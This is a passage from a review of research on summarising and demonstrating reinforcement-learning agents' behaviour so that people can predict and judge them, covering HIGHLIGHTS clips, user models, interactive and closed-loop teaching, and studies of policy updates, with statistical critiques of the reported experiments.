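The p-value may be too small. The analysis has 777 degrees of freedom, far more than 60 people could provide, because it treated each person's seven answers about a policy as separate evidence. Someone who disliked a policy would have given it seven bad ratings. Everyone also judged the same two policies, so the experiment can't show how often critical states would help people choose between other policies.

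People who had seen critical states were also less inclined to take over from either policy than people in the other groups (p = 0.006). The researchers interpret this as the method building trust, but the method could also make people too trusting. The study's main test combined all seven critical situations instead of checking whether people took over in the ones the worse policy couldn't handle.

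### Highlights from a game

A single moment can be hard to interpret, so Amir and Amir show short clips. Their program runs an agent through 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man, in which a player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and calculates how important each moment is. It keeps the five most important moments found so far, replacing the least important whenever it finds a more important one. Each becomes a clip of 40 steps, ten of which come after the important moment. The program leaves at least 50 steps between choosing one moment and considering the next so that the clips don't overlap.

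These clips can still be repetitive if the most important moments are all close encounters with ghosts. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. A less important moment can then stay if nothing else in the summary resembles it.

Amir and Amir trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play for them. They earned ten cents each time they chose the better player.

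In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips and clips from the start of the agent's play. Their odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. (The paper prints p = 0.001 for the comparison with random clips, but the reported statistic gives about 0.008.) The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been easy. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent took more risks early on, and participants often called its play risky. A passenger who sees only the start of a new car's driving could be misled in the same way.

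The second experiment, with another 48 people, compared the two versions of HIGHLIGHTS with random clips, and both versions did better. The more varied summaries helped most with the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, where people's odds of choosing correctly were 4.2 times as high as with the basic version. Participants often explained their choices by saying they had seen the weaker agent get caught by a ghost, or the better one eat a ghost.

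People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they chose. For the middle pair in the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary may think it is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

Both experiments tested whether people could identify the better player, which doesn't require predicting what either player will do next. A viewer can see that one player is good at luring ghosts without knowing which way it will turn at the next junction.

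The selection also depends on the agent's own action values, and a badly trained agent may misjudge what matters. Amir and Amir consider this a weakness and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. Huang and colleagues see this dependence as the point of the method, because a passenger should know if a car has learned nothing special about red lights.

Methods like these have become common. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 29 works that summarise a policy, 13 of which use sequences of behaviour and eight of which use critical states.

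### Does the viewer infer an objective or copy similar cases?

After watching a robot's demonstrations, a viewer still has to work out what it will do in other situations. She could infer the robot's objective, or she could copy, expecting the robot to act as it did in the most similar situation she has seen. Copying is roughly what a program does in imitation learning. The experiments with the simulated highway car suggested that people did at least some copying.

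Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues compared the two possibilities in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They built one kind of summary for a learner who infers the agent's objective and another for a learner who copies its behaviour, then gave each kind to both learners.

The summaries for the learner who infers use an algorithm by Brown and Niekum. Suppose the robot takes action a* in state s when it could have taken a′. If its policy is optimal, its weights w must satisfy

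w · (μ(s, a*) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0

where μ(s, a) is the total of each feature the robot can expect after taking action a, with later moments counting for less. Each observed choice therefore rules out some weights, as in the merging example. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of trajectories that rules out everything the complete policy would rule out. Lage and colleagues cut this set short when it exceeded their limit on length, and filled it up with random trajectories when it fell below.

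The program builds summaries for the learner who copies by treating every state as a point in a network, with stronger links between states that have similar features. The learner knows the robot's action at the points in the summary and predicts the rest by spreading the known actions along the links. The program repeatedly adds the state that would leave the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere. This method does not model goals or rewards.

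Lage and colleagues ran simulations in three settings: a grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man maze, and a simulator of HIV treatment in which the agent switches two drugs on or off based on six patient measurements. A learner nearly always predicted the policy best from a summary designed for its own way of learning. One exception was in Pac-Man, where the learner that infers did about as well with the summary designed for the other learner. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* reports related simulations in which some summaries for Pac-Man and HIV treatment worked fairly well for a learner they weren't designed for, but none did on the grid.

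The researchers then recruited 147 people online, 75 for the grid and 72 for HIV treatment. Each person saw one kind of summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The HIV summary had 12 states, each shown as a bar chart of the six measurements with the treatment written above. The researchers disguised the names of the disease and drugs. The grid summary had 24 states, with arrows for the agent's moves. Guessing would be right 25% of the time for HIV treatment, which has four possible actions, and 20% of the time on the grid. The table shows how people and the two computer learners did on the same questions.

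| Setting | Summary designed for | Program that infers | Program that copies | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Inferring | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| HIV treatment | Copying | 33% | 67% | 45% |
| Coloured grid | Inferring | 100% | 11% | 37% |
| Coloured grid | Copying | 22% | 78% | 38% |

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the summary designed for copying (p < 0.001). This fits how they said they made their predictions, since 78% described comparing the new charts with the old ones and only one person described something like working out what each treatment was for. In the grid task, the choice of summary made no significant difference (p = 0.24). About 27% of people described inferring a goal, such as reaching a blue square, and 15% described copying. The other answers were too vague to classify.

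The HIV result shows that people copy demonstrations when they have little alternative. Predicting an agent from its objective requires knowing what each action will lead to, and these participants had no good way of knowing what an unnamed drug would do to six unnamed measurements. Lage and colleagues had expected this to discourage inference. A passenger knows roughly how a car responds to its brakes and steering, so she is probably more like the participants who saw the grid.

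On the grid, the 20 people who described inferring a goal got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. This doesn't prove that inferring a goal caused the better predictions, because more attentive people could have been both more accurate and more likely to work out the goal. Those who inferred a goal also did no better with the summary designed for them.

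The nine test questions exaggerate how much the choice of summary matters in ordinary use. Lage and colleagues chose them so that each computer learner would do well with its own summary and badly with the other. With the summary meant for inferring, the learner that copies was right on 76% of all the unseen HIV states but only 33% of the test questions. People might also have shown a smaller difference on more typical states.

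People also did not use the features the designers had in mind. Some participants thought the agent on the grid was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions had explained that only tile colour mattered. In the HIV task, some compared the heights of the bars and others the overall shape of the chart. Even a summary designed for the right way of learning can fail if the viewer is using different features.

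### Fitting the summary to the viewer

If people generalise differently even on the same grid, no single summary will suit them all, and one remedy is to let them ask for what they need. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, had already proposed that agents and people create summaries together. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, built a system that combines examples chosen by an algorithm with examples chosen by the user.

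Their running example is a rescue robot that moves around a grid, always avoiding a pond. Its priorities are to put out a fire, clear debris, pick up a patient and then visit the hospital. An observer might reasonably assume instead that it does the nearest task first, or that it picks up the patient first because it looks like an ambulance. The system represents the user's beliefs as probabilities over a set of such hypotheses. In the experiments, Qian and Unhelkar generated the hypotheses by assigning the robot's true feature weights to the features in every possible order, so four different weights would give 24 hypotheses. After each example, the system updates the probability of every hypothesis by Bayes' rule.

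The system chooses examples to maximise the fraction of states in which the user would predict the robot's action correctly. It searches through sequences of examples instead of greedily choosing one at a time, because an example can be more useful early in a lesson than later. Between examples, the user can pick any state and see what the robot would do there.

Qian and Unhelkar tested this combination on three tasks against lessons that used only the algorithm's examples and against exploration by the user alone. People who had the combination learned more than those who saw only the algorithm's examples, probably because they could check suspicions that the algorithm had no information about. Interactive teaching also reduced the time people needed to form an accurate mental model, and they preferred it. A user who only explores may not know what she has misunderstood, so she may never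 ask about the situation that would surprise her.

The list of hypotheses remains a weak point. If the user believes something that isn't on it, the system can't represent her mistake. In a paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop collection that Alon, Barnby and colleagues edited, Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein propose a Bayesian method that does without a list. It allows the robot's rewards to take any value and draws samples from what a learner would believe after seeing the demonstrations so far. It then scores each possible action by

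P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, R̃) over the samples R̃

where R* is the true reward function. If the robot would take an action with probability 0.9 but the learner expects it with probability 0.3, the score is 3. If she already expects it with probability 0.9, the score is only 1, and showing it would teach her little. The program plans a path that collects high scores over several steps, so the demonstrations concentrate on what the learner doesn't yet expect.

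In simulations on a small grid with three goals, the method gave a simulated learner a better estimate of the rewards than ordinary demonstrations did. Choudhury and colleagues have not yet tested it with people, but they plan to. The simulated learner updates its beliefs exactly as the method assumes, and Lage and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that people will.

### Several robots working together

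A person supervising a team of robots has to predict how each robot will act, which robot will do each task, and in what order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study teams in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only its immediate surroundings. Because the robots share no clock, it can be unclear which of two robots finished its task first.

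Their program combines the robots' separate records into one partial order. Suppose one robot clears debris and then helps carry a patient, while another puts out a fire and then helps carry the same patient. The records show that both the debris and the fire came before the patient, but not which of the two came first, so the summary leaves that open. The summary can also be compact. For nine robots with seven tasks, the program's diagrams had eight nodes each, whereas showing every robot's task sequences separately took 534 nodes.

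Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people recruited through university mailing lists. Each person answered six questions using the new summaries and six using separate graphs for each robot. The new summaries were presented as a table of who did what and a list of rules about order, rather than as diagrams. On average, people answered 4.25 of the six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs, a significant difference. They rated the two almost the same, except that they found the new summaries slightly more complete.

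Participants answered questions such as whether one task always had to come before another, or which robots were most likely to do a task. Much of that information was already in the summary, so the study mainly shows that people could read the summary more accurately. Asking people to predict what the team would do if a robot broke down or a new fire started would be a harder test.

### Demonstrations after the robot has changed

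All these summaries assume that the robot's policy stays the same. If the robot keeps learning, an earlier demonstration may no longer show what it does, and the new behaviour isn't necessarily better. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied what to show people after an update so that they can decide whether to accept it. Little work had compared policies, and only two of the 29 works on policy summaries in Saulières' survey do so.

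The agent in the study moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. The researchers told participants how many points each ball and hazard was worth. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected any moves they disagreed with. A program then searched a small set of policies that the researchers had trained in advance and offered the one that best matched those corrections. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

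One group got no demonstration and had to accept every update. The others watched the old and new policies side by side on one board and chose between them. Depending on the group, the board was the one they had just corrected, a random one, or the one on which the two policies' scores differed most. The analysis included 280 people, 62 to 76 per group.

People who saw the board with the largest difference were the most accurate at choosing the policy that scored better on average across 18 boards. Their advantage came mainly from cases where the update was harmful. In those cases, they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected, which is worse than guessing at random. The update often fixed what people had complained about on the corrected board, but they could not see what it had broken elsewhere.

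The tests counted individual updates rather than people. One person's decisions are likely to resemble each other, so the p-values are probably somewhat too small. For harmful updates, the reported statistic exactly matches 56 correct choices out of 77 in one group and 29 out of 69 in the other. A more careful analysis is unlikely to eliminate a difference that large.

The board with the largest difference could also mislead people. Suppose a new policy scores one point more than the old one on 17 boards and ten points less on the eighteenth. The new policy is slightly better on average, but the demonstration would show only the board where it does much worse. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining this board with the one the person corrected. Participants were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration, and they thought the corrected board was better at showing how their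 feedback had changed the agent, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem with showing only that board.

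## Ordering demonstrations around what the learner expects (2019–2022)

Choudhury and colleagues chose demonstrations that a simulated learner did not yet expect. Lee, Admoni and Simmons had already tried a similar idea on people in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot estimates which objectives a person still considers possible, predicts what each would lead the person to expect, and shows a situation in which it acts differently. The method builds on a technique for finding the fewest demonstrations that would teach a computer program, which the same researchers had adapted for people a year earlier, with mixed results.

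### What a detour rules out

In the 2022 version of the delivery task, the robot still loses 1 point for every step, and it loses 3 for mud. It also earns 3.5 points for recharging its battery, which matters only where there is a charging station. The first demonstration is again a two-step detour around a patch of mud, which shows that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps.

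Next, the robot comes to two patches of mud that take four extra steps to go around. The learner might well expect another detour, since she doesn't yet know how far the penalty for mud exceeds the penalty for two steps. The robot goes straight through, so the penalty for mud is at most that of four steps.

That conclusion holds only if the direct route incurs the mud penalty once. If both patches counted, the robot would lose 6 points by going through and only 4 by taking the detour, so it would go around. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) gives the second limit as mud being "less costly than four actions", which fits a single penalty. In one layout that would work, the second patch is beside the first, so it blocks the two-step detour but the robot still crosses only one patch.

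As with single actions, the weights must satisfy an inequality whenever the robot takes a trajectory ξ and rejects an alternative ξ′:

θ · (φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0

In the first demonstration, the robot's route has one fewer mud crossing and two more steps than the direct route, so −θ_mud + 2θ_step must be at least 0. With the true weights of −3 and −1, this sum is 3 − 2 = 1.

Each alternative the robot rejected divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary, and the learner keeps the half-space on one side. The region where all these half-spaces overlap is the demonstration's behaviour equivalence class, the set of objectives under which the robot would still have been right to act as it did. A complete policy also has a behaviour equivalence class, which is usually smaller because it involves more rejected alternatives.

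The learner often doesn't need to narrow the possibilities further. On a grid without diagonal moves, two routes between the same points always differ by an even number of steps. A robot that has to cross only one patch of mud will therefore make the same choices whether the penalty for mud is 2.5, 3 or 3.5 steps.

Lee and colleagues measure how much the learner still has to find out by the area of the remaining region. Doubling all the weights changes nothing, so they treat each objective as a direction, or a point on the surface of a sphere, and the region is a patch of that surface. For the delivery robot, if the learner knows from the start that each step is penalized, the areas are as follows.

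| Demonstrations seen | Possible cost of mud, in steps | Share of the sphere left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything | 50% |
| Two-step detour taken | At least 2 | 7.4% |
| Four-step detour refused | At most 4 | 46% |
| Both | Between 2 and 4 | 3.5% |

### The fewest demonstrations for a computer program

Brown and Niekum found that Cakmak and Lopes's method, which tries to shrink the remaining volume of possible weights, often stops too early. If the robot demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state, the learner can infer that they are worth exactly the same. The weights that make them equal form a flat sheet with no volume, so the method stops, even though the sheet may contain many different objectives.

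Brown and Niekum's method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, chooses demonstrations without measuring volume. It first finds all the half-spaces that the robot's complete policy implies and discards the redundant ones. (If mud is at least as bad as two extra steps, there is no need to show that it is at least as bad as one.) It then works out which of the remaining half-spaces each possible demonstration would establish, and repeatedly adds the demonstration that establishes the most new ones until all are covered. The method is named after the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest collections that together include every item on a list.

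They compared the two methods on 20 random grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action. With ten million samples, the volume method took nearly three hours per grid and chose about eight demonstrations on average. A program that learned from these demonstrations picked a wrong action in 19% of states. The set-cover method took about a second and chose about 17 demonstrations, and a program that learned from those picked a wrong action in 0.7% of states.

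Brown and Niekum state the same 1 − 1/e guarantee for their method that applies to Huang and colleagues' threshold learners. But that guarantee concerns how many limits a fixed number of demonstrations can cover. The standard guarantee for the number of demonstrations needed to cover every limit is weaker, because it loosens as the number of limits grows. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) derives this second kind of guarantee for a learner that copies actions, and shows that finding the smallest lesson for such a learner is as hard as set cover.

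Brown and Niekum also built a learning program that takes into account that someone chose its lesson. For each candidate objective, it computes how informative a lesson the set-cover method would have produced. It lowers the candidate's probability if the actual lesson would have been an odd choice for teaching that objective. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, the program learned from fewer demonstrations than one that considered only whether the demonstrations were optimal. Lee and colleagues did not include this kind of reasoning in their model of people.

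### Easier demonstrations first

Set-cover demonstrations are few and tend to show choices between nearly equal options. That suits a program that draws every possible conclusion from each demonstration. Lee and colleagues suspected that people would struggle, because the more a demonstration rules out, the harder it may be to work out what it rules out. In their 2021 study, they therefore put easier demonstrations before the set-cover ones, a form of the teaching method called scaffolding.

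For the delivery robot, they calculated the remaining area for each of 25,600 possible demonstrations and sorted them into six groups by area. The lesson draws on every other group, so that each demonstration is clearly more informative than the one before. It ends with the set-cover demonstrations. Among suitable candidates, the program prefers scenes that look like the previous one and contain little clutter, such as mud that doesn't affect the route. If the only change is an added patch of mud and the robot takes a different route, the learner can see why. Booth and colleagues recommended this kind of contrast a year later.

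Lee and colleagues tested these ideas online with 162 people and three small grid games. The first was the delivery task. In the second, the robot chose between two goals worth different amounts, and in the third, it could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for later steps. Plain shapes and colours replaced the mud and the skateboard so that people couldn't guess what was good or bad. After each lesson, participants had to produce the robot's best route in six new environments, and only a route with the highest possible score counted as correct.

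The first 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per game. Those who saw the set-cover demonstrations got 61% of the routes right, compared with 65% for those who saw moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for those who saw the least informative ones. The differences were not significant, so Lee's later claim that the set-cover demonstrations led to the poorest learning goes too far. But with 18 people per group, there was no sign that people gained the advantage a program would have gained from the set-cover demonstrations. People also rated those demonstrations as the least informative.

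The other 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. The order made almost no difference. People who saw demonstrations of rising difficulty and people who saw the same ones in reverse both got 89% of easy tests and 69% of medium ones right. A third group, which saw only highly informative demonstrations, did better on hard tests than the group that saw rising difficulty (46% against 34%, p = 0.05), and slightly but not significantly worse on the other tests.

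This pattern suggests that people did best on tests that resembled what they had watched, as you would expect if they were partly copying. But in their written comments, more participants described working out the robot's trade-offs than copying its moves. The instructions may have encouraged this by explaining that the score was a weighted combination of features.

People who saw simple, similar-looking scenes got 45% right on hard tests, compared with 31% for people who saw cluttered, dissimilar scenes (p < 0.001). But the first group also found their lessons more puzzling and more effortful. Participants could not go back to earlier demonstrations, and some mistook two similar scenes for the same one and wondered why the robot had behaved differently. Similar scenes therefore work better if the learner can compare them directly, and in 2022 the researchers let people rewatch earlier demonstrations.

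They also removed a rule that had confused people. In the 2021 games, the robot could quit at once if finishing the task wasn't worth it. The program compared quitting with the other actions, but people tended to assume that the robot would finish and to think only about how it would do so.

### Choosing by what the learner would predict

The 2021 method scored each demonstration as if the learner had seen nothing before it, so it would rate a repeat as just as informative as the first showing. But an earlier demonstration can make a later one much more informative. In the delivery robot example, if the learner knows only that the robot's objective penalizes steps, the refused four-step detour rules out about 8% of the objectives she considers possible. If she has already seen the two-step detour, the same demonstration rules out 53% of the objectives she still considers possible.

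The method also compared the robot's route with alternatives that hardly anyone would think of. Standard IRL generates an alternative by changing one action and then having the robot take the best route from there. With two patches of mud ahead, this can produce a route that goes around the first and through the second. No objective in the delivery task would lead to such a route. A person who thinks the robot is heavily penalized for crossing mud would expect it to avoid both patches, which requires changing several actions. Because it considers the wrong alternatives, the program can count a demonstration as ruling out possibilities the learner never had in mind, or fail to detect that the demonstration contradicts what she expected.

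The 2022 algorithm takes its alternatives, called counterfactuals, from a model of what the learner believes:

1. Start with the region of objectives that the learner considers possible. In the study, this was every objective that makes steps costly.
2. Draw a sample of objectives from that region.
3. For every demonstration the robot could give, compute the route that each sampled objective would lead the learner to expect. Wherever that route differs from the robot's, add the half-space that it implies.
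4. Divide the area of the region before the demonstration by the area that would be left after it, and show the demonstration for which this ratio is highest.
5. Shrink the region accordingly and repeat until no demonstration shrinks it any more.

The algorithm uses a ratio because a long, narrow region has little area to lose. Cutting it short could settle an uncertain weight while removing hardly any area, so comparing differences would undervalue that demonstration. (The pseudocode printed in 2022 checks for a ratio of 0, which cannot occur. Lee checks for a ratio of 1, which means no change.)

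If the robot could choose only between the two mud demonstrations, it would start with the two-step detour, which shrinks the region by a factor of 6.8. The refused detour then shrinks it by a factor of 2.1. Unlike the probabilistic learners that Huang and colleagues modelled, this learner still rules objectives out completely. If she misunderstands one demonstration, the robot could be left with a badly wrong idea of what she believes.

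Lee and colleagues also tried introducing features gradually. The delivery robot would first show demonstrations about only mud and steps, then about only recharging and steps, and finally about all three. It has to start with two features because a demonstration shows only how much one feature matters relative to another. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method as it stands would not scale to a robot with dozens of them.

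### Predicting which questions people will get wrong

The same calculations can estimate how hard it will be for someone to predict what the robot will do in a new environment. In 2021, Lee and colleagues used the area of weights that would remain possible if the correct route were shown as a demonstration. A learner needs only a rough idea of the weights to predict a route that many different objectives lead to, but a precise one if few do. This measure predicted difficulty well. People got 89% of easy tests right, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

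In 2022, they replaced the area with an overlap, which is the share of the objectives the learner currently considers possible that would lead her to the correct route. The smaller the overlap, the harder the question should be for her. Suppose the question is what the robot will do when avoiding mud takes a four-step detour. The overlap is about 92% for a newcomer and 47% for a learner who has seen only the two-step detour.

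A sound demonstration can make a learner worse at predicting some situations until another demonstration limits her conclusion from the other side. Similarly, people who had watched the simulated car merge only ahead wrongly expected it always to do so. This mistake is usually a reason to suspect copying, but someone who infers objectives could also make it if all her evidence points one way.

### The study of 216 people

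For the 2022 experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the delivery and skateboard games and replaced the two-goal game with one in which the robot crossed two kinds of penalized tile. Half the participants saw demonstrations chosen by the new counterfactual method, and the other half saw ones chosen by the 2021 method. Within each half, some people saw the features introduced gradually and others did not. All the lessons used simple, similar scenes and would have left a perfect reasoner with the same amount of uncertainty.

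Everyone watched five demonstrations in the delivery and tiles games and seven in the skateboard game, then predicted the robot's route in six new environments per game. The researchers excluded four people whose answers were far worse than everyone else's. The others got 86% of easy tests right, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones, and they were less confident on harder tests.

These results support the overlap measure but don't show that it improves on the simpler one from 2021, which separated easy from hard tests at least as clearly. The researchers did not compare the two on the same questions. They also calculated the overlap for one assumed learner, who knew only which features were good or bad, so the study did not test whether the measure can predict what a particular person will find hard.

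Counterfactual selection made no significant difference to the overall score. It seemed to help with hard tests and hurt with easy ones.

| Tests | Counterfactual selection | 2021 method | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83% | 90% | 0.002 |
| Hard | 44% | 37% | 0.048 |

People who saw the counterfactual lessons also reported more mental effort and watched each demonstration slightly more often (1.23 times on average, compared with 1.15). Some extra effort makes sense because the method deliberately shows people what they don't expect.

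Introducing features gradually had no significant effect on scores or reported effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that three features were too few for it to help. But judging by the scores of the four separate groups, gradual introduction may have mattered when combined with counterfactual selection.

| Group | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |
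| Counterfactual, all features from the start | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| 2021 method, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| 2021 method, all features from the start | 91% | 39% | 67% |

The lower scores on easy tests came entirely from the people who saw counterfactual lessons with all the features from the start. The counterfactual group that was shown the features gradually did as well on easy tests as any other group and scored highest on hard ones. But its overall score implies that it got about 68% of medium tests right, compared with 71% to 75% in the other groups. It also reported the most effort, with a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 2 in every other group. The overall differences between the four groups were not significant.

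The poor result of the group that did badly on easy tests may be weak evidence about the algorithm as designed. The original algorithm would have covered everything in fewer demonstrations than the other groups saw. To keep the numbers equal, the researchers changed it in two of the three games to choose demonstrations with 70% of the greatest possible gain.

### Effects from a single game

The results also depend heavily on the skateboard game. When Lee analysed the games separately, counterfactual selection had a significant effect on scores only in that game, where people scored 49% with it against 27% without it on hard tests, and 59% against 77% on easy ones. The 22-point gap on hard tests is enough by itself to produce the average gap of 7 points across the three games. The main findings from 2021, on simple scenes and on highly informative demonstrations, were also significant only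 in the skateboard game.

The extra effort, by contrast, was significant only in the tiles game, so it is doubtful that people did better on hard tests because they worked harder, or that doing better required more effort.

Lee's explanation is that the skateboard game needs more planning. A learner can judge a detour around mud by looking at the area near the mud, but to predict whether the robot will fetch the skateboard, she has to compare the whole route to the goal via the skateboard with the direct route. Lessons may matter more where the robot is harder to predict. But one game can't establish this, and the skateboard game differed from the others in more than planning. A driving study could test the idea by comparing a single merge with a choice between two long routes.

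Learners might have done worse on easy tests because the teaching went too fast. *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) describes the aim as showing behaviour that differs from the learner's expectations just enough to teach her something, because she may be unable to make sense of too large a difference at once. But the 2022 algorithm always picks the demonstration that rules out the most, so it starts with the biggest surprise unless something limits it. Introducing features gradually does limit it, which would explain why the people who learned that way kept their scores on easy tests.

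Alternatively, people may have remembered the later demonstrations better, which covered the finer trade-offs needed for the hard tests, while the easy tests relied on earlier material. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, favour the view that the lesson moved on too quickly. The robot had fixed the whole lesson in advance, so a participant who misunderstood the first demonstration still saw later ones chosen for someone who had understood it. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) had already pointed out this limitation of set-cover teaching in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

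## Testing the learner and correcting mistakes during teaching (2024–2026)

Suppose a learner watches the delivery robot take a two-step detour but doesn't notice the mud it avoided. If the robot chose all its demonstrations in advance, it next shows her that it will go through mud rather than take a four-step detour. She may conclude that the robot doesn't mind mud at all, and the later demonstrations will build on that mistake.

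A human teacher would ask the learner a question and go back over the material if she got it wrong. Lee and colleagues built this into their method in 2024, using two ideas from education research. One is the zone of proximal development, the range of material slightly beyond what a student can already manage. This range shifts at a different pace for each student, so a teacher has to keep checking it. The other is the testing effect, the tendency of people to learn more if they spend part of their study time answering questions.

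### A lesson with tests

The robot first breaks its objective down into separate limits on the weights, such as mud costing at least two steps. It groups related limits into lessons and again introduces the features gradually. Each lesson follows the same procedure:

1. The robot gives a few demonstrations, each adding one new limit. It chooses them by comparing its own route with those the learner is likely to expect, as in the 2022 method.
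2. It gives her a diagnostic test, which is a new environment in which she has to draw the route she thinks it will take.
3. If her route is right, the robot moves on to the next lesson. If not, it shows her how her route differs from the correct one.
4. After a wrong answer, it also gives a remedial demonstration of the limit she missed, followed by another test.
5. If she gets that test wrong too, the robot stops demonstrating and gives her more tests with feedback until she gets one right.

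The test scenes are cluttered and look different from the demonstrations, which makes it harder to succeed by copying. The remedial demonstrations use simple scenes so that the learner can concentrate on the one thing she missed.

The robot works out what she missed by comparing her route with the correct one, which may reveal a mistake unrelated to the lesson's topic. For example, if she sent the robot out of its way to a charging station during the lesson on mud, the remedial demonstration would deal with recharging. But a learner who guesses the correct route, or reaches it from a wrong idea of the weights, moves on without correction.

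### Tracking what the learner may believe

The 2022 method could not have used these tests, because it assumed that the learner rules objectives out completely. A wrong answer limits what she could believe, just as a demonstration does. Suppose she predicts that the robot will go through mud when it would actually take a two-step detour. She seems to think that mud is no worse than two extra steps, but according to the robot's records, she has already learned that it is at least that bad. Only objectives that treat mud as exactly as bad as two extra steps satisfy both limits, so the model has almost no objectives left to attribute to her.

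Lee and colleagues replaced this model with a particle filter, which represents something uncertain by a large set of guesses. Each guess, or particle, is one objective the learner may have in mind, with a probability attached. After each demonstration or wrong answer, the robot multiplies the probability of every particle by a factor that depends on which side of the new limit it lies:

factor = 1 if n · x ≥ 0

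factor = exp(κ n · x) if n · x < 0

Here x is the particle's list of feature weights, scaled to length 1, and n is an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the side that fits the evidence. The formula leaves out a constant that cancels when the robot rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. On the side that doesn't fit, the factor falls off exponentially, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve on the surface of a sphere.

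The number κ sets how much the learner learns from each piece of evidence. At κ = 0 she learns nothing. Lee and colleagues used κ = 2, which worked well in practice. At that value, even the objective furthest from the boundary has about 14% (e⁻²) of the probability of one that fits the evidence.

An example with four invented candidates shows the difference this makes. The candidates differ in their penalty for mud, and the example leaves out recharging. The learner sees the robot take the two-step detour, then wrongly predicts that it will cross the mud in a test where it would take the same detour.

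| Cost of mud, in steps | At the start | After the demonstration | After the wrong answer | Exact learner after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.08 | Ruled out |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 | Ruled out |
| 3 (true) | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 | Ruled out |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | Ruled out |

The wrong answer makes the robot less sure that she understood the detour, and the two lowest costs become more plausible again. The change is small because κ is low, so it would take more than one wrong answer to substantially change the robot's estimate of what she thinks.

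The filter measures the distance between lists of weights, which doesn't always match how strange the resulting behaviour would be. In this example, after the demonstration, the probability that she thinks mud is harmless falls to 0.17 times its earlier value. The probability that she thinks the robot gains three points by entering mud falls less, to 0.24 times its earlier value, although that belief would lead her to expect the robot to go looking for mud.

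After many updates, a few particles may hold nearly all the probability, leaving the robot with little detail about what the learner believes. The robot detects this using the effective sample size, 1/Σp², where p is each particle's probability. This equals the number of particles when they are equally probable and falls to 1 when a single particle has all the probability. When it drops below a set threshold, the robot draws a new set of particles, mostly from the probable regions, and adds a little random noise so that they don't all coincide. Huang and colleagues' learner model kept the same candidates throughout.

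The filter can also fail when the particles have gathered in one region and the learner gives an answer that contradicts nearly all of them. Multiplying their probabilities can't move the estimate to a region with no particles. If the total probability, before rescaling, drops below another threshold, the robot resets the filter by scattering new particles over the side that fits her answer. Lee and colleagues took this idea from robot navigation, where a robot must work out its position again after somebody picks it up and moves it.

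To choose the next demonstration, the robot picks 25 particles that are far apart, since neighbouring ones tend to predict the same route. It then computes the route each particle would lead the learner to expect. Computing the best routes during a lesson would be slow, so Lee and colleagues computed them in advance for 2,500 objectives. For each particle, the robot uses the routes for the closest objective.

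### The study of 206 people

Lee and colleagues tested the method online with 206 people, using the delivery game and a second grid game. In the second game, the robot normally lost 1 point per step, but only about 0.5 on a marked path and 0.2 on a skateboard. Abstract shapes again represented the mud, the skateboard and other game elements, but the researchers told participants which features affected the score.

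The researchers compared three kinds of teaching, with 68 people in each group after two were excluded. One group saw only demonstrations, which the robot had chosen in advance. The second also took a diagnostic test after each lesson and got feedback on wrong answers. The third had the full loop, which added remedial demonstrations and further tests. The median number of demonstrations and tests combined was the same in every group, at 11 in the delivery game and 22 in the skateboard game. Everyone then predicted the robot's route in six new environments per game.

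The researchers scored these predictions by regret, which is how much less reward the predicted route gets than the robot's own route under the robot's true objective. Lower regret means a better prediction.

| Game | Demonstrations only | Tests and feedback added | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Skateboard | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
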